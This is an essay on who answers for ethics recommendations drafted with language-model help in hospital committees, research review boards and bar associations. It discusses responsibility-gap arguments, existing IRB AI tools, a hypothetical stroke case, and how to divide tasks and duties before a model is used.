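# Who answers for an ethics recommendation when a language model helped to write it

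## Ethics recommendations and who answered for them before language models

An ethics recommendation is a reasoned statement of what people ought to do, or may do, in a particular case or study. Hospitals, universities and professional associations have committees that issue them. A hospital's ethics committee may advise on whether doctors should switch off a ventilator, a research board rules on whether a drug trial may enrol volunteers, and a bar association's committee tells lawyers how their profession's rules apply to a conflict of interest. Until recently, people wrote all of the reasoning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft it, and some committees, their staff and the companies that supply the committees have begun to use these programs for parts of the work. If a recommendation that a model helped to write leads to harm, patients,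 research participants and regulators will want to know whether the committee's members, the institution, the vendor that supplied the model or a product built on it, or nobody answers for it. Even before language models, this responsibility was divided among several people, and not always clearly.

### What a committee's word is worth

In hospitals the work is mostly clinical ethics consultation. A patient, relative, nurse, doctor or administrator asks for help with a conflict or doubt about values in a current patient's care, and one consultant or a small team responds. The draft third edition of *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, the professional standard of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), sets out the steps. Consultants read the medical record and relevant policies, talk with everyone involved, identify the ethically acceptable options with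 a rationale for each, and make a recommendation when appropriate. Most recommendations concern procedure, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter, assessing whether the patient has the capacity to decide, or holding another family meeting in a week. If a proposed plan is unethical, consultants should advise against it, and if only one plan is justifiable, they should explain why the others are not. If several are acceptable, ASBH urges caution about recommending a single one.

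An ethics consultant's recommendation is advice, and the people who asked for it can disregard it. A patient with capacity may refuse any treatment, and a legally authorised surrogate generally decides for a patient who lacks capacity. Clinicians judge which treatments are medically indicated, and an administrator may decide what the hospital offers. Disputes can go to the courts as a last resort.

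Some ethicists think consultants now give too little moral guidance. In *Who am I to Say?*, Frush and Curlin (2026) complain that consultants mostly negotiate procedure and keep their own moral judgment to themselves, and they want training that prepares consultants to give directive counsel. What a consultant answers for depends on the kind of advice given. A consultant who recommends another family meeting answers for running a fair process, while one who writes that dialysis ought to stop has made a moral judgment and must be able to defend it.

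Texas is the best-known exception to the advisory rule, because a committee's finding there has legal effect. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act, a hospital's ethics or medical committee reviews a doctor's refusal to continue life-sustaining treatment for a patient who can no longer communicate. If the committee finds the treatment medically inappropriate, the hospital must help to look for another facility, and after a waiting period the doctor and hospital may stop providing it. An error in the finding can therefore lead to a patient's death. The state legislature lengthened the waiting period from 10 days to 25 in 2023. A family can ask a court for more time, but the court decides whether there is a reasonable expectation of finding a provider willing to take the patient, not whether the committee reasoned well.

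Research ethics review is normally binding. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on human participants, and most drug trials, before the work starts. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and university or hospital officials cannot overrule a refusal. If the board refuses a study, federal rules require it to give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond. For many minimal-risk studies, a single experienced reviewer may give approval on the board's behalf, but only the full board may refuse.

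Bar associations, the professional bodies of lawyers, mostly give advice. A lawyer asks whether planned conduct would break the rules, and a committee of other lawyers writes an opinion. Courts and disciplinary authorities may find the opinion persuasive, but in most US states it does not bind them, and the lawyer who relied on it still answers for the conduct. Associations publish these opinions for the whole profession, so a mistake in one can misdirect many lawyers.

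### Who answered for it

Anyone who wanted to challenge a recommendation could go to the consultant or committee members who had given the reasons. The clinician or investigator who acted on it answered for the act. The institution, which chose the committee's members and set their workload, answered for whether they were fit for the job. Evan DeRenzo, editor of the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026), gives the traditional ranking of these parties, in which the senior physician is and must remain the senior responsible party. She was writing about surgery with AI tools, where a surgeon has the instruments in hand. Applied to ethics advice, her rule establishes who answers at the bedside but doesn't specify what the advisers are responsible for.

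It also leaves open what "responsible" means. The death of Ellen Roche, a participant in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, illustrates the different senses. Federal investigators attributed her death in part to an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the investigator and the IRB each took part of the blame. Causal responsibility belongs to everything that contributed to the death, including the drug, the incomplete search and the IRB's approval. A person can bear it without being at fault. Role duty is what a person's position required beforehand. The investigator had to look for known dangers, and the IRB had to weigh them. Answerability is being able and obliged to give one's reasons, such as why the search stopped where it did and why the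 IRB accepted it. Blame is the judgment that someone fell short without a good excuse. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or suffer a penalty, and its rules differ from those for blame. A careless committee member may escape it, and a hospital may owe compensation for an employee's mistake that no manager could have prevented. Accountability combines answerability with consequences for the person if the explanation fails.

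Roche died long before anyone could ask a chatbot to review a protocol, but the weakness her case exposed remains. Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, describes it in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025). He says investigators don't worry much about a study's ethics because they see catching errors as the IRB's job, while the IRB trusts them to have got the science right. "They are both relying on each other," Harter says. When only these two parties are involved, an inquiry can still work out who should have checked what. But both may come to rely on a language model too, and it cannot be called before an inquiry.

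Ethics committees did not always give reasons either. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, a Japanese pilot study of ChatGPT published in 2025, opens by describing ordinary review in Japan, where some boards organise their comments by study design, risk and benefit while others write as little as "no issues". An investigator who receives only "no issues" has a decision and a board that answers for it, but no explanation of how the board reached it. Any fair comparison with a model has to start from how committees actually work.

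### What a language model produces

A language model is a program first trained to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, steers its output towards what users find helpful. Given a summary of a case, the program computes the probability of each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Because its training documents include medical ethics textbooks, journal articles and professional codes, the answer reads much like an ethicist's note. It names the issues, weighs considerations on each side and often ends with a recommendation. A model analysis is text of this kind about a case before a committee.

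A model's analysis may give good reasons, but nobody is committed to them. When a consultant writes that a feeding tube would burden a patient more than it would help, colleagues can ask what she means by burden. They can expect her to apply the same standard next week, and her reputation suffers if she was careless. A model will generate an answer to the same question, but it has no job to lose and no duty to the patient, and a differently worded prompt may produce an equally fluent argument for the opposite course. In *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems*, the bioethicist Rahimzadeh reports that in her group's experiments ChatGPT defaulted to principlism, the approach that balances autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, and applied other ethical frameworks only when the user asked for them. A reader of the finished analysis would not know that the model had used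 the framework by default.

Byrnes and Robinson (2024) argue in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI* that staff who follow a program whose workings they cannot inspect may be unable to explain and justify a treatment decision to the patient, to colleagues or to those who oversee them. A person can still check the model's argument, adopt it and answer for it as her own, but this depends on her being able to check it properly. Joel Jiehao Seah, a doctoral student in biomedical ethics at the National University of Singapore, doubts that IRB members are well placed to do so. He told Kusterbeck that doctors have the training to question a diagnostic tool, whereas boards consist of clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, and many have no ethicist. However, these same members have judged investigators' arguments without that training for decades. If nobody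 can check the model's argument, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should seemingly answer although no one meets the conditions for doing so.

### Four ways in

How a model enters the process affects who knows about it, and so who could check.

The committee may run its own tool. The IRB at Appalachian State University launched one in June 2025, built on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Researchers upload a draft application and within 15 to 30 seconds receive comments on matters such as risk assessment, recruitment and whether the study might qualify for exemption. App State reports that more than 80% of the applications it receives each year need edits, and it describes the tool as drafting support that does not replace official review. But administrators can rewrite the prompts, so their reading of the rules shapes an application before any board member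 sees it. Hosseini and colleagues describe a University of Pittsburgh trial that used OpenAI and Gemini models to screen animal research protocols before human experts reviewed every one. On average, at least 80% of the errors the models flagged were real, but the models had difficulty with tables and with classifying pain and distress.

A staff member may also turn to a general chatbot for a draft. In a Northeastern University post, *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (1 December 2025), Erik Williams writes that his office uses platforms like Claude daily to help draft feedback and materials. He tells researchers that they are accountable for whatever they submit, however they generated it, and that they should not let AI replace human risk assessment. That rule covers what researchers send in. An investigator who receives the office's feedback cannot tell how much of it a person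 wrote unless the office discloses it. The hospital equivalent would be an ethicist who has a model summarise the patient's record, find the relevant laws and policies or write up a family meeting. Stroud and Sharp list all three as existing opportunities in *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (2026), but they also ask whether such a tool would capture subtle points of agreement and disagreement in the meeting. A committee working from the write-up would have no way to notice what was missing.

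The third way a model can enter ethics review is through a vendor's review platform. UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025), a conference session, presented a joint project of the University of California, San Francisco, and Huron, which supplies its IRB software. The partners are adding an AI layer that validates determinations, automates checklists and flags compliance gaps in research regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. They hope eventually to have it review whole applications before submission. Validating determinations is close to the work that board members answer for, but the members did not design the check and may not know when the vendor changes it.

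Univo IRB, by contrast, is a commercial IRB with its own platform, which makes it easier to identify whom to question. In September 2025 it announced an AI workflow that flags complex or ambiguous issues for human deliberation. The company claims that early adopters report turnaround times up to 60% shorter and more consistent determinations. These are marketing figures, and the announcement gives no baseline, number of studies or method. It also does not identify the technology as a language model.

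In the fourth route, a clinician with an ethical problem asks a chatbot instead of requesting a consultation from the committee. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University who sits on a hospital ethics committee, warned that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has entered a note in the chart. Clinicians have motives for bypassing the committee. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres, some of whom found ethics committees unhelpful and avoided them. But a consultation often depends on facts that come out only in conversation with the family and the care team, and the chatbot has only what the clinician types. No committee member has given reasons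 for the recommendation, and the clinician may be the only person who knows that a model contributed.

When Klugman tried hypothetical cases on Google's Gemini in 2024, its answers became less certain as the cases grew more detailed, and it recommended an ethics consult each time. Newer models can't be counted on to be this reticent. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit of newer models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, put 60 dilemmas to each model and used a yes-or-no answer as its main outcome.

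Research boards also receive model-written text in the applications they review. Harter's IRB has added a question to its form about whether AI helped to write the protocol. Hosseini and colleagues see a particular danger when models from the same company help both to prepare an application and to review it, because the reviewing model may judge the other model's work too favourably.

### How far it has gone

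In November 2025 Seah told Kusterbeck that IRBs were not using generative AI to support their reviews, though some were becoming more open to the idea. He expected for-profit boards to move first because they have the means to build such systems quickly. Unless "review" has a narrow meaning, his statement seems to conflict with the tool Appalachian State had launched in June and the practice Northeastern described a month after he spoke. Appalachian State's tool works on drafts before submission. Northeastern's office writes feedback with a model's help, which a reader could class as clerical, but telling an investigator to change a consent form is part of review in any ordinary sense of the word. Seah's claim holds best for the central part of review, where members judge whether a study's risks are acceptable.

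Companies describe a faster change. *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026), published in March by Advarra, a large commercial IRB, calls AI a routine part of preparing and reviewing research proposals. It promotes the paper by Hosseini and colleagues, who include Advarra staff, but that paper is more guarded. They found minimal guidance on AI in research oversight and no evidence that any committee had used an AI system as a voting member. Some guidance has begun to appear. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* for IRBs cover both the boards' internal use of AI tools and their review of studies about AI.

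Few surveys could settle the matter. *Perceptions of AI Tools in Preparing Research Study Materials* (2025), a questionnaire for a master's thesis at Johns Hopkins, was still seeking respondents among researchers and IRB staff that October, and it concerns how protocols and consent forms are prepared rather than how they are judged. The evidence on hospital ethicists is mostly impression. Stroud and Sharp, writing in August 2026, sense that bioethicists have been more sceptical of AI agents than other health professionals have, and they treat using a model for a second opinion on an ethicist's moral reasoning as a future possibility. The warnings about clinicians who consult chatbots instead of ethicists come without usage figures, and those consultations are also the least likely to leave a record. None of these reports covers the committees that write opinions for bar associations.

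## Why a model-shaped recommendation may leave no one answerable

A committee can keep a full record of how it used a model and still be unable to say who answers for the result. Suppose doctors ask a hospital ethics committee about a man who has had a severe stroke and cannot speak for himself. His daughter wants them to remove the breathing tube. His brother wants a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe that allows long-term ventilation. The committee's coordinator types a summary of the case into the hospital's language model. The model's analysis recommends against the tracheostomy, mainly because the man told his daughter ten years ago that he would never want to live on machines. The members find this persuasive, change a few words and adopt it. The man dies, and his brother asks why one old remark settled the matter. Every member voted for a paragraph that treated the remark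 as decisive, but none of them decided how much it should count.

### The argument for a gap

The best-known argument that nobody may answer for such an outcome comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. He began with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. If someone burns his house down with a candle, he answers for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer does. Both rules assume that somebody could predict and control the thing. Matthias thought that learning machines undermine this assumption, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

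1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she had enough control over it and knew enough of the relevant facts.
2. When a machine learns its behaviour from examples or experience, its makers and operators sometimes can neither control nor predict what it does.
3. For some of the harms that such machines cause, therefore, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
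5. It must therefore either blame people for what they could not control, which is unjust, or find another way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

In the stroke case, a committee member had considerable control, at least formally, because she could have voted no, asked for another meeting or rewritten the paragraph. Her knowledge was more limited. She could read the argument and the facts in the summary, but she did not know what the coordinator had left out or whether a slightly different prompt would have produced the opposite recommendation.

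The hospital chose the tool and set the committee's workload, but it took no part in this analysis. At most it knew how the tool had performed on test cases. Matthias did not think such statistics help, because a tool that performs well on average can still make an error in a given case.

The vendor may be two companies, one that trained the model and can change it, and another that built the product and wrote the standing instructions that shape every analysis. Neither company knows about the particular case. Every party can therefore truthfully say that it lacked something, such as knowledge of the patient.

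Matthias considered having a human expert verify the output and take responsibility for it. He rejected this for one of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because it was meant to serve rural areas that had no senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he added, nobody would need the machine. He also thought supervision impossible where a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast to follow. Neither condition usually applies to an ethics tool, which has only the summary that someone typed and whose answer the committee can often take a day or a week to consider. The committee also already has experts who can check the answer, which the rural areas lacked.

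This makes the argument much weaker for ethics advice than for the machines he had in mind. But his remark about need still has some force, because a committee uses a model largely to save time and saves little time if its members have to redo the analysis to check it.

### Whether language models change the argument

Several of Matthias's machines learn while they work. One elevator system, for example, adapts to the traffic in its building until the manufacturer can no longer predict where the elevator will wait. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors* that language models are different, because a model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay fixed while people use it, and any memory of earlier conversations belongs to the product built around the model. One of Matthias's grounds for a gap therefore largely does not apply to a committee's tool, since the tool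 does not normally become less predictable to its makers by learning during use, and the vendor decides when the model changes.

His other reason was that nobody can tell what a neural network knows by reading its weights, which is still true enough for Bertina and Shakeri to apply his conclusion to language models. They argue that users feel they have a counsellor when no single person is responsible for the advice, and that it becomes unclear how responsibility is divided among designers, providers, regulators and the users themselves. Their paper is a preprint, both of them work for an AI company, Bertix AI, and their subject is people who take private troubles to a chatbot without a professional involved. Their argument applies fairly well to a clinician who asks a chatbot instead of the ethics committee, but less well to the committee itself, which exists to put professional judgment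 between the advice and the patient.

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that a prompt brings values as well as information into the output, which is a reason to think that users have more control than Matthias's operators did. Someone who requests an "objective analysis" of why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion has already chosen the conclusion. In the stroke case, a coordinator who asks whether a tracheostomy would respect the patient's stated wish has already made the old remark central. The coordinator has an influence over the output that an elevator passenger does not have over the elevator, so it is fair to ask the coordinator about the wording.

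This control has limits. Germani and Spitale note that the effects of instructing a model to act as an expert vary with the model and the task, and that no prompt can make up for biased training data. They conclude that users, developers, institutions and societies share responsibility for the output. This list of contributors is hard to dispute, but the brother cannot tell from it whom to ask.

### Many contributors and four kinds of gap

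The brother would have had some of this trouble even without a computer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. They connect these gaps with what Thompson, in 1980, and others after him called the problem of many hands. When many small contributions result in a harm, there may be no contributor who did enough, or knew enough, to deserve the blame. Any committee has this problem, leaving aside whether it can answer as a group. A model adds more contributors, most of whom have never met, and makes it harder to reconstruct what each contribution did.

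Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the responsibility gap is really four gaps with different causes. Matthias wrote about culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame. In the stroke case, this depends on what people did. If the members voted without reading the analysis, they are at fault and there is no gap. If they read it carefully, the coordinator summarised in good faith and both companies tested their products properly, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But a careful committee working without a model can also make a mistake that is nobody's fault, so a model at most makes this gap more common.

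The gap in moral accountability is more troubling here. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term for people's reduced ability to explain their reasons to one another, and their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis. The committee members are in that position when the brother asks about the remark. This gap exists whenever the people who issued a recommendation cannot explain it, even if nobody was careless and the recommendation was right.

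Public accountability is the narrower duty of a public body to explain itself to a forum that can question it, pass judgment and impose consequences. An advisory consultation in a private hospital may have no such forum. The duty matters more for research boards at public universities, and arguably for the Texas committees whose findings allow a hospital to stop treatment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how computer systems moved discretion in public agencies from the officials who dealt with citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public seldom sees. Discretion shifts in a similar way, on a smaller scale, when administrators write the prompts for a research board's screening tool.

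Their fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before any harm occurs. People either don't see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. A manager at a vendor may believe that faster ethics review benefits everyone and that bad advice is the hospital's problem. A committee member may know that she ought to question the analysis but not do so, because she hasn't been trained to and the committee has nine more items on its agenda.

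### Reasons to deny that there is a gap

Some philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, think this worry is mistaken. According to Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, Tigard argues that people normally assign responsibility in complicated situations and to unconventional subjects. A pet's owner, for example, has to answer for damage the pet causes, even if the owner had no direct control over it and could not have foreseen what it did. A hospital that runs an ethics tool seems to be in a similar position. The brother could complain to the hospital, which might in some circumstances have to compensate him.

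This is a good answer to the question of who pays, but a less good answer to the brother. A dog's owner does not have to give the dog's reasons for biting, because nobody thinks it had reasons that the neighbours are entitled to hear. An ethics recommendation is supposed to rest on reasons, and the brother wants the committee to give them.

*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends a related conclusion by considering resentment and similar attitudes. It makes no sense to be angry with a car that breaks down, and the paper argues that people can justifiably take the same detached view of AI systems, so AI does not undermine the way people hold one another responsible. It seems right that the brother should question people rather than the software, but those people may have nothing to tell him.

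Simpson and Müller accept that there will be harms for which nobody is culpable, but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which exists for bridges but not yet for AI. Their reply is stronger for ethics advice, because an engineer can count collapses, but a hospital that wanted to set a tolerable rate of wrong recommendations would first have to agree on which ones were wrong.

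Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people embrace certain kinds of responsibility gap. Such a gap is understandably attractive to a committee that has to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, when either choice will haunt somebody. But the gap that relieved the committee would also leave the losing patient's family with no one to hear them out.

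Bleher and Braun take a position between these camps. They study a "digital tumour board", a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions that scores treatment options for breast cancer. If a recommendation harms a patient, the developers, the hospital and the treating physician are among the candidates for responsibility. Bleher and Braun call this spread of responsibility diffusion and hold that it becomes a gap only when people manage it badly. In German hospitals, for example, the head physician already answers for the medical side of a department, while management answers for staff and equipment. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, likewise propose "shared responsibilization". A hospital could allocate duties for its ethics tool before anyone uses it, so that the brother would know whom to approach, but that person might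 still be unable to explain the recommendation.

### Taking answerability on

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too much responsibility, rather than too little as critics usually complain. By responsibility he means answerability, which requires no fault. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he took care.

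Nearly everyone in the stroke case is answerable by this test. The members, the coordinator, the hospital and the two companies all contributed to the outcome, and all had some duty to guard against bad advice. Someone who contributed only a little is still answerable, though their obligation to answer may be weaker, or it may make sense to approach someone else first. A company would be answerable even if the committee would have reached the same conclusion unaided, because Kiener counts only what actually brought the outcome about.

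Kiener argues that having so many people answerable creates a practical dilemma. The brother can't realistically question everyone, but singling out one person would be arbitrary and unjust. The committee's chair can help by voluntarily taking responsibility. If she declares that she will answer for the recommendation, she permits others to hold her to it, and they do her no injustice by asking her first. Kiener had earlier argued that a declaration could create responsibility where none existed, but many readers found it hard to see how words alone could do that. In the newer account, the chair was already answerable before she made the declaration. Kiener (2025) has since made strict answerability the central idea of a book.

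This proposal is attractive to a committee and easy to adopt, but it has limits. Blame requires a fault, so a declaration cannot make a careful person blameworthy, and a careless person deserves blame whether or not she declared anything. The declaration must also be voluntary. If a hospital tells a junior ethicist to sign for a tool she did not choose and cannot inspect, it has put her in a moral crumple zone, where she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled.

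A more serious limit is that the answer Kiener accepts from the driver would not be enough from the chair. He thinks the driver may discharge his duty just by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. That is enough for the driver because the parents are not asking him to defend a judgment, but the brother is asking the chair to defend one. If she tells him that the committee did its best, she has accepted his question without answering it.

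### What professional roles settle

A simpler reply is that a professional's role already determines who answers. People who join an ethics committee accept a duty to give reasons for its recommendations, however they arrived at those recommendations. A judge who signs an opinion drafted by her clerk is answerable for every line. Northeastern's research office applies the same rule to what investigators submit. Kiener's account supports this, since the obligations that make people answerable in his examples mostly come with their jobs. A test engineer has to test for unusual conditions, and a designer has to make warnings clear.

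The reply also deals neatly with the member who cannot explain the recommendation. Someone who signs what she does not understand has failed in her role, and she answers for that failure. She controlled whether to sign, and she knew that she did not follow the argument. Both of Matthias's conditions are met, and there is no gap. This seems to me the right verdict on most real cases. <br>

Blaming a committee member is fair only if she could reasonably have done better. If a hospital gives its committee forty minutes for six cases, careful checking is impossible and the hospital is partly at fault. Members also have different roles. A lay member of a research board is appointed to judge a study as a participant might, not to audit arguments. If every member reasonably assumes that checking the model's reasoning is someone else's role, they can all do their own jobs properly and still leave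 the reasoning unchecked.

At best, the appeal to roles establishes that someone is obliged to give reasons, but holding a role doesn't make a person able to give them. The brother may learn that the chair was wrong to sign without ever learning why the remark counted for so much.

### Advice that no later fact can refute

In most of medicine, evidence other than an explanation can show that a decision was right. If a program classifies a scan as showing lung cancer, a pathologist can examine the tissue. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that doctors can use deep-learning models accountably without any explanation of how the models reach their outputs. This is plausible for reading scans, where a doctor can say she relied on a program because it had proved more accurate than her colleagues.

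The central judgment in an ethics recommendation has no such record. The stroke patient's death does not show that the committee was wrong, since everyone expected him to die without the ventilator, and years of survival on a machine would not have shown that the tracheostomy was right. Later facts can expose some errors. Someone may find that the analysis misstated the law, that a written directive contradicts the old remark, or that a research board missed a known danger of a drug, as in Ellen Roche's case. But no test can show how much weight a remark made ten years earlier deserves. Answering for that judgment largely means giving reasons for it and responding when someone challenges them.

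Economists call a service a credence good when buyers cannot observe its quality directly. Bertina and Shakeri cite research that treats algorithmic advice this way and finds that users judge it by how fluent and confident it sounds. They also report an experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, more empathetic and better overall, yet preferred to take their own problems to a human. The ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, and personal dilemmas are not clinical cases. But a committee member who skims a polished analysis without working through the argument has little more to go on than those readers had.

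### Borrowed reasons

A signer who accepts a model's moral conclusion without understanding the reasons for it practises moral deference. People routinely defer about facts, and nobody objects if a nurse believes that a drug damages the kidneys because a pharmacist told her so. It seems stranger for a doctor to believe that he must not lie to a dying patient only because a colleague said so, but philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with moral deference.

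Critics of deference can grant that the doctor's belief is true, and even that he knows it, but still object that he lacks moral understanding. He cannot explain why the lie would be wrong, or work out what to do about a patient who has asked not to hear her prognosis. Another criticism is that nobody can reliably pick out a moral expert to defer to, because checking the expert's past judgments takes the same knowledge the person lacks.

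Defenders reply that deference is sometimes better. A manager who knows that he favours his friends does well to ask a fair-minded colleague whether a promotion is just, and to follow her answer even if he can't quite see why it is right. On this view, people can pass on moral knowledge much as they pass on other knowledge, and the doctor's case seems odd only because he should already know something so basic.

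The defence depends on having good grounds to trust the adviser. The manager has watched his colleague for years, but a committee has much weaker grounds for trusting a model whose conclusion may change with the wording of the prompt. Years of testing might give committees good reason to think a model's moral conclusions are sound, and a private person might then be justified in acting on them. A signer, unlike a private person, would still have a duty to justify the recommendation to the people who have to live with it, and knowing that the conclusion is probably correct would not equip her to do that.

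A signer who can only repeat the model's reasons is still answerable in Kiener's strict sense, because she contributed to the outcome and had a duty to guard against harm. But he also says that answering means giving the reasons for which one acted and the good one saw in doing so, which he contrasts with an eyewitness's detached report of what happened. A signer who reads the model's paragraph aloud is close to being an eyewitness, because she can report the model's analysis of the remark but cannot say what she herself saw in it.

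The brother could find out whether the chair can answer for the argument by asking her a few more questions. Would the remark have counted for as much if the man had made it at thirty, after watching a film? What if he had also told his brother that he wanted doctors to try everything? What would have changed the committee's mind? If the chair can answer, she has made the argument her own, and it doesn't matter that it began with a model, any more than if she had found it in a textbook. If she can't, she is obliged to answer but unable to, and the gap in moral accountability is real even though her name is on the page.

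Members of ordinary committees also rely on reasoning they can't check themselves. A chaplain may vote for a recommendation because he trusts the intensive care doctor's account of what a tracheostomy involves, and the lawyer may leave the theology to the chaplain. This does little harm as long as someone on the committee understands each part and can explain it when the family asks. When the crucial step came from the model and everyone deferred to it, no one on the committee can explain that step. The chair could prompt the model to justify the paragraph, and it would probably generate a respectable argument. But the committee could not have acted on an argument produced after its decision, so she would mislead the brother if she presented it as the committee's reason.

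### Little credit and full blame

Someone who signs generated text can deserve full blame for its faults but little credit for its merits. This credit–blame asymmetry arises because credit requires a real contribution to what is good in the work, while negligence is enough for blame. If the analysis is excellent and the chair merely pasted it in, she deserves little praise, because the insight did not come from her skill or effort. If it is bad, she may deserve as much blame as if she had written it, because she should have caught the mistake.

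Someone who signs a recommendation that a model helped to write may be blamed if it is wrong but get little credit if it is good. Supervisors have long worked under a similar asymmetry, though it may seem unfair. A senior lawyer who files a junior's brilliant brief unread earns little admiration for it, but she is in trouble if it is wrong. The asymmetry shrinks as the signer does more of the work herself. Germani and Spitale distinguish a user who asks a model for knowledge from one who supplies the evidence and context and uses the model to organise them. A chair who decided for herself how much the remark should count, and had the model set out her reasoning clearly, can take credit for the judgment as well as blame.

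If colleagues will think less of a good recommendation once they learn that a model produced it, and will blame the chair in full for a bad one either way, she gains nothing by disclosing the model's part. If she did not disclose it, the brother would spend his meeting with the committee questioning its members about reasoning that he wrongly believed was theirs.

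## Dividing the work and the duties before a model is used

In the stroke case, the problems began before the coordinator used the model. Nobody at the hospital had decided whether staff could ask it for a recommendation or only for a summary, and nobody was responsible for finding out how it treated a patient's old remarks. A committee can settle both matters in advance. It has to choose which tasks the model may do, and then agree with the hospital and the vendor on each party's duties when the model does them.

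### Four tasks and the judgment in each

The fullest list of tasks comes from *Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025), which proposes adapting language models to the work of individual research ethics boards. Developers would train a general model further, first on regulations and the research ethics literature, then on the board's own policies, past decisions and letters to investigators. They would also connect it to a searchable store of those documents, so that each answer could draw on the relevant ones. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decisions. The design is untested, and the paper ends by calling for pilot studies. It gives the model four tasks, each of which requires more judgment than its name suggests.

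In pre-review screening, the model checks an incoming application for missing documents and possible ethical problems, and proposes a review category. Under US rules, an exempt study is free from most review requirements, a single experienced reviewer can approve an expedited one, and the full board considers the rest. Deciding that a study is exempt takes much more judgment than noticing that a consent form has no contact number, because someone has to estimate how the study could hurt the people in it. Suppose a sociologist wants to interview undocumented farm workers about their employers. If the model proposes "exempt" because the study consists only of interviews, and a busy administrator clicks to confirm, no board member may see the application.

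The board would be slow to discover such mistakes, because an investigator whose study wrongly escapes full review has no reason to complain. A member could look for them by reading a random sample of the applications the model proposed to exempt. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also note that risks in social and behavioural research, such as a loss of privacy in an online focus group, are often subjective. US exemptions cover a lot of survey and interview research, so the model would often propose an exemption where its estimate of risk is hardest to check. Hosseini and colleagues suggest a safer order, in which a person first decides that a study needs only expedited review and an AI tool then checks that the application contains everything this decision requires.

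Preliminary review goes further by having the model write a report that summarises the study, identifies ethical issues and relevant precedents, and tentatively assesses risks and benefits. Human reviewers use the report as a starting point, so the judgment about what deserves a mention passes to the model. In the Japanese pilot study, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, researchers had GPT-4o list a trial's benefits for participants ten times with detailed instructions and ten times with ordinary prompts. It listed the same two benefits every time with the detailed instructions, but between three and eight with the ordinary prompts, including compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, which few ethicists would count as benefits of joining a trial. The detailed instructions worked better, but whoever writes them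 influences how attractive a study looks before any reviewer has weighed its risks.

The models in the pilot also shortened "trastuzumab BS", the Japanese name for a near-copy of a cancer drug, to "trastuzumab", the name of the original. A reviewer who read only the report could have assessed the wrong product. We can't tell from the pilot how often reviewers would catch such an error, because a single assessor marked the output and the researchers made no comparison with a human board.

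In consistency checking, the model compares the board's draft decision with earlier decisions and with policy, then prompts the board to justify any departure or reconsider. Members have at least formed their own view by then. Hosseini and colleagues, who are sceptical of most other uses, accept this one if the institution has validated the tool and runs it on its own systems. But the model still selects the past cases to compare, and two trials of the same drug may look alike in the files even though one recruits prisoners. The check also makes it easier to repeat an old decision than to depart from it. In SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB*, Seah prefers to call the stored cases "decision summaries" rather than precedents, because a board should be free to disregard decisions it now considers mistaken.

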